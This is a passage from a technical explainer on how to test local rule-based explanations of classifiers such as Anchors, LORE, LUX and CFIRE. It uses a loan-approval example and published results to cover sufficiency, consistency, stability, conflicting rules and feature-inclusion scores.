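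The rule {B} showed the same effect, with a precision of 1 on the bank's records and 1/2 on artificial applicants. Realistic inputs are a poor way to find out which features a model uses, because features that the auditor needs to vary separately occur together in them. The precision figures in the table refer to different sets of images, so they don't show which anchors describe the classifier best.

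### Sufficiency and consistency

Let e(x) be the explanation that a method gives for input x. Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures for it, in which x′ is another input from the same distribution:

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = P\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid x' \text{ satisfies } e(x)\big)$$

$$\text{consistency}(x) = P\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

A rule's sufficiency is its precision, while its consistency is measured only on the people who received that rule as their explanation. In the farm worker's case, 2,364 people received the first anchor, and the model made the same prediction for all of them, so the anchor's consistency is 1. Another 389 people satisfied the anchor but received a different explanation and the opposite prediction, which lowers its sufficiency but not its consistency.

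Consistency can reveal a problem that sufficiency doesn't. Suppose 100 applicants have low incomes and the bank denies 95 of them. It gives 90 of the denied applicants a more specific reason, and gives the other five and the five approved applicants the reason "low income." For a denied applicant given this reason, sufficiency is 0.95, because 95 of the 100 low-income applicants were denied. Consistency is only 1/2, because five of the ten applicants given the reason were approved. The reason alone doesn't show whether an applicant was denied or approved.

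To estimate either measure from n cases, Dasgupta and colleagues use

$$\hat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[N_i > 1]\,\frac{N_i^{\text{same}} - 1}{N_i - 1}$$

N_i is the number of cases in the comparison group for case i, and N_i^same is how many of them get the same prediction as case i. The formula subtracts 1 so that a case does not count as evidence for its own explanation. A case that is alone in its comparison group scores zero.

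This makes the estimate cautious but biased. Dasgupta and colleagues tried four ways of explaining a linear model's ratings of film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Explanation | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words of the review | 0.00 | 0.00 |

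An explanation that lists every word in a review has a true score of 1 on both measures, but its estimated score is 0 because no other review contains the same words. Some anchors likewise had too few matching reviews to be assessed, so the figure of 0.61 for Anchors doesn't mean that 39% of the reviews covered by an average anchor were exceptions. In another test, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both the model and its own explanation. The explanation was therefore always correct, but the estimate still took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

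Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is different, two methods can look identical on a finite sample of any size, even though one has a sufficiency and consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Coarser explanations are easier to check. SHAP's true consistency is perfect by construction, but the researchers estimated it at 0.02 on the income data before rounding the weights and 0.95 afterwards.

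The choice of population can also change which method scores highest. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data at random into two parts, with about three-quarters of the low earners in the first and about three-quarters of the high earners in the second. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first part (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885).

### Running the method again

Stability is the easiest property to test, because the auditor only has to explain the same case several times and compare the results. Some variation comes from random sampling, and LOREsa reduces this variation by merging several trees. The definition of the neighbourhood also matters, because equally plausible choices of its size, shape and sampling method can produce different rules for the same case (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026, *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*).

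Feature weights vary in the same way. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME's ranking of features before and after dividing a numerical feature into ranges. With the same random seed, the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.986. Rerunning LIME with only the seed changed gave a correlation of 0.944, so changing the seed affected the ranking more than dividing the feature did.

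Stability is weak evidence of correctness. A program that always answered {A} for the loan applicant would be stable but wrong, while one that alternated between {A, B} and {A, C} would be correct every time despite being unstable. A second answer can help an auditor, since it may be another true reason for the decision.

### Why opposing rules cannot overlap

Suppose the bank tells one applicant "if income is low, then deny" and another "if debt is not high, then grant". Both rules apply to anyone with a low income and little debt. The model can make only one decision about such a person, so at least one of the rules has an exception and is therefore incorrect.

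In the loan model, neither rule holds for every applicant it covers. Four of the 16 kinds of applicant satisfy both rules, although the first rule predicts denial and the second predicts approval. The model denies the two kinds with a short credit history, which contradicts the second rule, and approves the two with a long history, which contradicts the first. The auditor can find this conflict from the rules alone. Querying the model about one applicant in the overlap then shows which rule is wrong for that applicant, and provides the kind of counterexample that a solver would return.

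Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call this negative overlap. They repeated the 2018 Anchors experiments on three datasets with four types of model and computed an anchor for every validation case. They then used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy two anchors with different predictions. The table shows the share of these pairs that overlapped.

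| Model | Re-arrest | Lending Club | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |

These percentages look small because there are so many pairs. Boosted trees on the income data had 565 anchors and 3,195 conflicting pairs, so each anchor conflicted with 11 others on average. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected such conflicts to be unlikely.

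Overlapping anchors can still meet their precision threshold. Everyone in the overlap is an exception to at least one rule, so for opposing rules R₁ and R₂,

$$P(\text{both apply}) \le (1 - \text{precision}(R_1))\,\text{coverage}(R_1) + (1 - \text{precision}(R_2))\,\text{coverage}(R_2)$$

If two conflicting rules each have a precision of 0.95 and cover 20% of inputs, their overlap can contain up to 2% of inputs. A conflict therefore proves that at least one of the rules is not correct, but not that Anchors broke its statistical guarantee. Siala and colleagues also searched the whole feature space. They excluded contradictory values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not impossible combinations of different features, so some conflicts may concern only people who could not exist.

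Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors conflict less when the model predicts better, but their figures only partly support this. On the Lending Club data, logistic regression and the random forest had almost the same test accuracy (83.5% and 83.6%), but their conflict rates were 9.38% and 1.18%. The neural network had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest conflict rate.

Rule length may partly explain the conflicts. When any combination of features is possible, two opposing rules overlap unless they set incompatible limits on the same feature. The rules {A, B} for a denial and "debt is not high and history is not short" for an approval don't overlap because they disagree about debt. Short rules about different features always overlap, so leaving out conditions makes conflicts more likely.

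### Repairing contradictions between neighbours

Bobek and Mozolewski count a contradiction only if real people fall into the overlap. They give every instance a rule, using LUX in their experiments, and compare it with the rules of its k nearest neighbours. Their score for the rule R_i is

$$\text{score}(R_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\frac{n_{ij}}{m_{ij}}\,\big(0.5 + 0.3F_{ij} + 0.2C_{ij}\big)$$

The sum includes only neighbours whose rules predict a different class. For each, n_ij is the number of nearby cases that satisfy both rules, and m_ij is the number that satisfy at least one. The sum leaves out pairs for which n_ij/m_ij is below 0.01. F_ij measures how much the features used by the two rules overlap, and C_ij adjusts for the rules' confidence.

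To repair an overly general rule, the program finds the single split that best separates the two classes among the real cases in the overlap. It adds this split as a condition only if the rule still covers the person it explains. In the loan example, credit history perfectly separates the two classes in the overlap. The first rule becomes {A, C} for a denial, and the second becomes "debt is not high and history is not short" for an approval. Both rules are now correct, and each is one condition longer.

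The improvement was smaller on real data. Across six datasets and 1,350 combinations of settings, the contradiction score fell by 10.6% on average, from 0.0254 to 0.0230. The average F1 score rose by 0.12%, which Bobek and Mozolewski describe as preserving fidelity. But they calculated F1 against the true labels, not the black box's predictions, so the increase does not show whether the repaired rules describe the model better.

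They also applied the method to a model that recognises what a coal-cutting machine is doing. They added rules written by experts and let the program narrow only the automatically generated ones. The contradiction score fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15%. Narrowing a correct rule can't make it false, but if the model's predictions really do conflict with the experts' rules in some situation, the repair removes the rule that an engineer could have used to discover the conflict.

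Because the score ignores regions with no data, it avoids conflicts over impossible cases, such as unmarried husbands. It also misses possible cases that are absent from the data, which could include a graduate with a low income, little debt and a long credit history.

### What happens when local rules are pooled

A user who wants to understand the whole model might collect many local rules and keep a representative selection. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CFIRE* on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They set the Anchors precision threshold at 0.9 and measured how often the pooled rules agreed with the network on the test cases the rules covered.

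CFIRE, their own method, starts with feature weights from LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. It finds groups of features that are often important together, uses only those features to draw boxes around cases with the same prediction, and chooses a small set of boxes that covers the cases. If a box also contains cases with other predictions, CFIRE divides it with a small decision tree. The table compares CFIRE with two versions of pooled Anchors on five of the datasets. The limited version could use only as many rules as CFIRE did, and the unlimited version could add rules until coverage stopped rising.

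| Dataset | CFIRE: precision (rules) | Anchors, limited: precision (rules) | Anchors, unlimited: precision (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.92 (3.3) | 0.98 (3.3) | 0.97 (12.9) |
| Home-equity credit | 0.89 (14.0) | 0.80 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Spam | 0.90 (9.2) | 0.70 (8.7) | 0.76 (21.7) |
| Vehicles | 0.61 (19.5) | 0.72 (19.5) | 0.70 (36.6) |
| Dry beans | 0.93 (34.5) | 0.86 (34.5) | 0.87 (64.0) |

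With no limit on the number of rules, pooled Anchors had a precision below 0.9 on nine of the 14 datasets. Part of the shortfall probably arises because the search estimates precision on artificial inputs, which are distributed differently from the real ones used in this test. When several rules applied to a case, the researchers used only the most accurate one, so these figures describe the pooled set and not an average anchor.

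The limit on the number of rules reduced completeness more. For 564 of the 700 networks, the limited Anchors set had no rule for at least one class or was no more precise than chance. Without the limit, this happened for 65 networks, all on two datasets, but the sets were on average 2.2 times as large as CFIRE's. CFIRE's sets had one of these failures for 13 networks. The comparison favours CFIRE somewhat, because CFIRE could use the best of three results for each network and its rule count set the limit for Anchors.

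CFIRE's rules also contradict each other. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026), Müller, Schneider and colleagues measured ambiguity, the share of test cases that satisfy rules for more than one class. With SHAP weights, it was 79% on the home-equity data, where the rules had an F1 score of 0.87. The score is high because it is computed after the program chooses between the conflicting rules. Removing rules that the program rarely chose cut the number of rules by 31% to 45% and ambiguity by 32% to 47%, depending on the source of the weights, while F1 on the test data fell by less than 0.1%.

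### Whether a rule uses the model's own features

The tests so far compare predictions, so they can miss a rule that gets the right answer from the wrong feature. Kozielski and colleagues propose that an explanation should also use the features that matter most to the model, in the same order of importance. To compare the features, they calculate

$$\text{inclusion} = \frac{|F_R \cap F_M|}{|F_R \cup F_M|}$$

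F_R is the set of features in the rule, and F_M is the set of the model's most important features, with the same number of features as F_R. At the bank where everyone with high debt has a low income, {B} passes every test on real customers, but its inclusion is 0 because the model's most important feature is income.

Their program builds this preference into the search. It first ranks the features, either for the whole model or for one prediction with SHAP, and considers conditions on the top feature before adding the next features to the list. On 21 datasets, the average inclusion was between 0.72 and 0.78 for these rules and between 0.34 and 0.52 for anchors, partly because inclusion was scored with the same rankings that guided the search. Rules built with a ranking were slightly less precise than rules built without one, and they agreed less with the black box, especially when one ranking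 was used for all predictions. Anchors had the highest coverage.

A false rule can also get a high score on this measure. For example, {A} has an inclusion of 1. The score of a rule with two conditions depends on which feature SHAP ranks second, but SHAP gives debt and credit history the same weight. If the program happens to list credit history before debt, {A, C} scores 1 and {A, B} scores 1/3, although both rules are correct.

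Near-ties like this are common in practice. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested how much of a SHAP ranking could be due to sampling error. For more than a quarter of the inputs in one experiment, it could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) argues that a plain ranking cannot show this uncertainty and that researchers should report it.

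*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a further problem with correlated features. Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the ranking of its features, and 68% of 77 public datasets showed this instability. The paper proves that no ranking of correlated features can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. This matters less when a bank explains a decision by one fixed model, since two trained models may really rely on different features, but the bank's explanation is still subject to sampling error.

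One remedy is to allow ties, as the ensemble method in *The Attribution Impossibility* does for interchangeable features. For the loan model, an auditor could then require the rule to include income, but would have no reason to prefer debt to credit history as the second condition.
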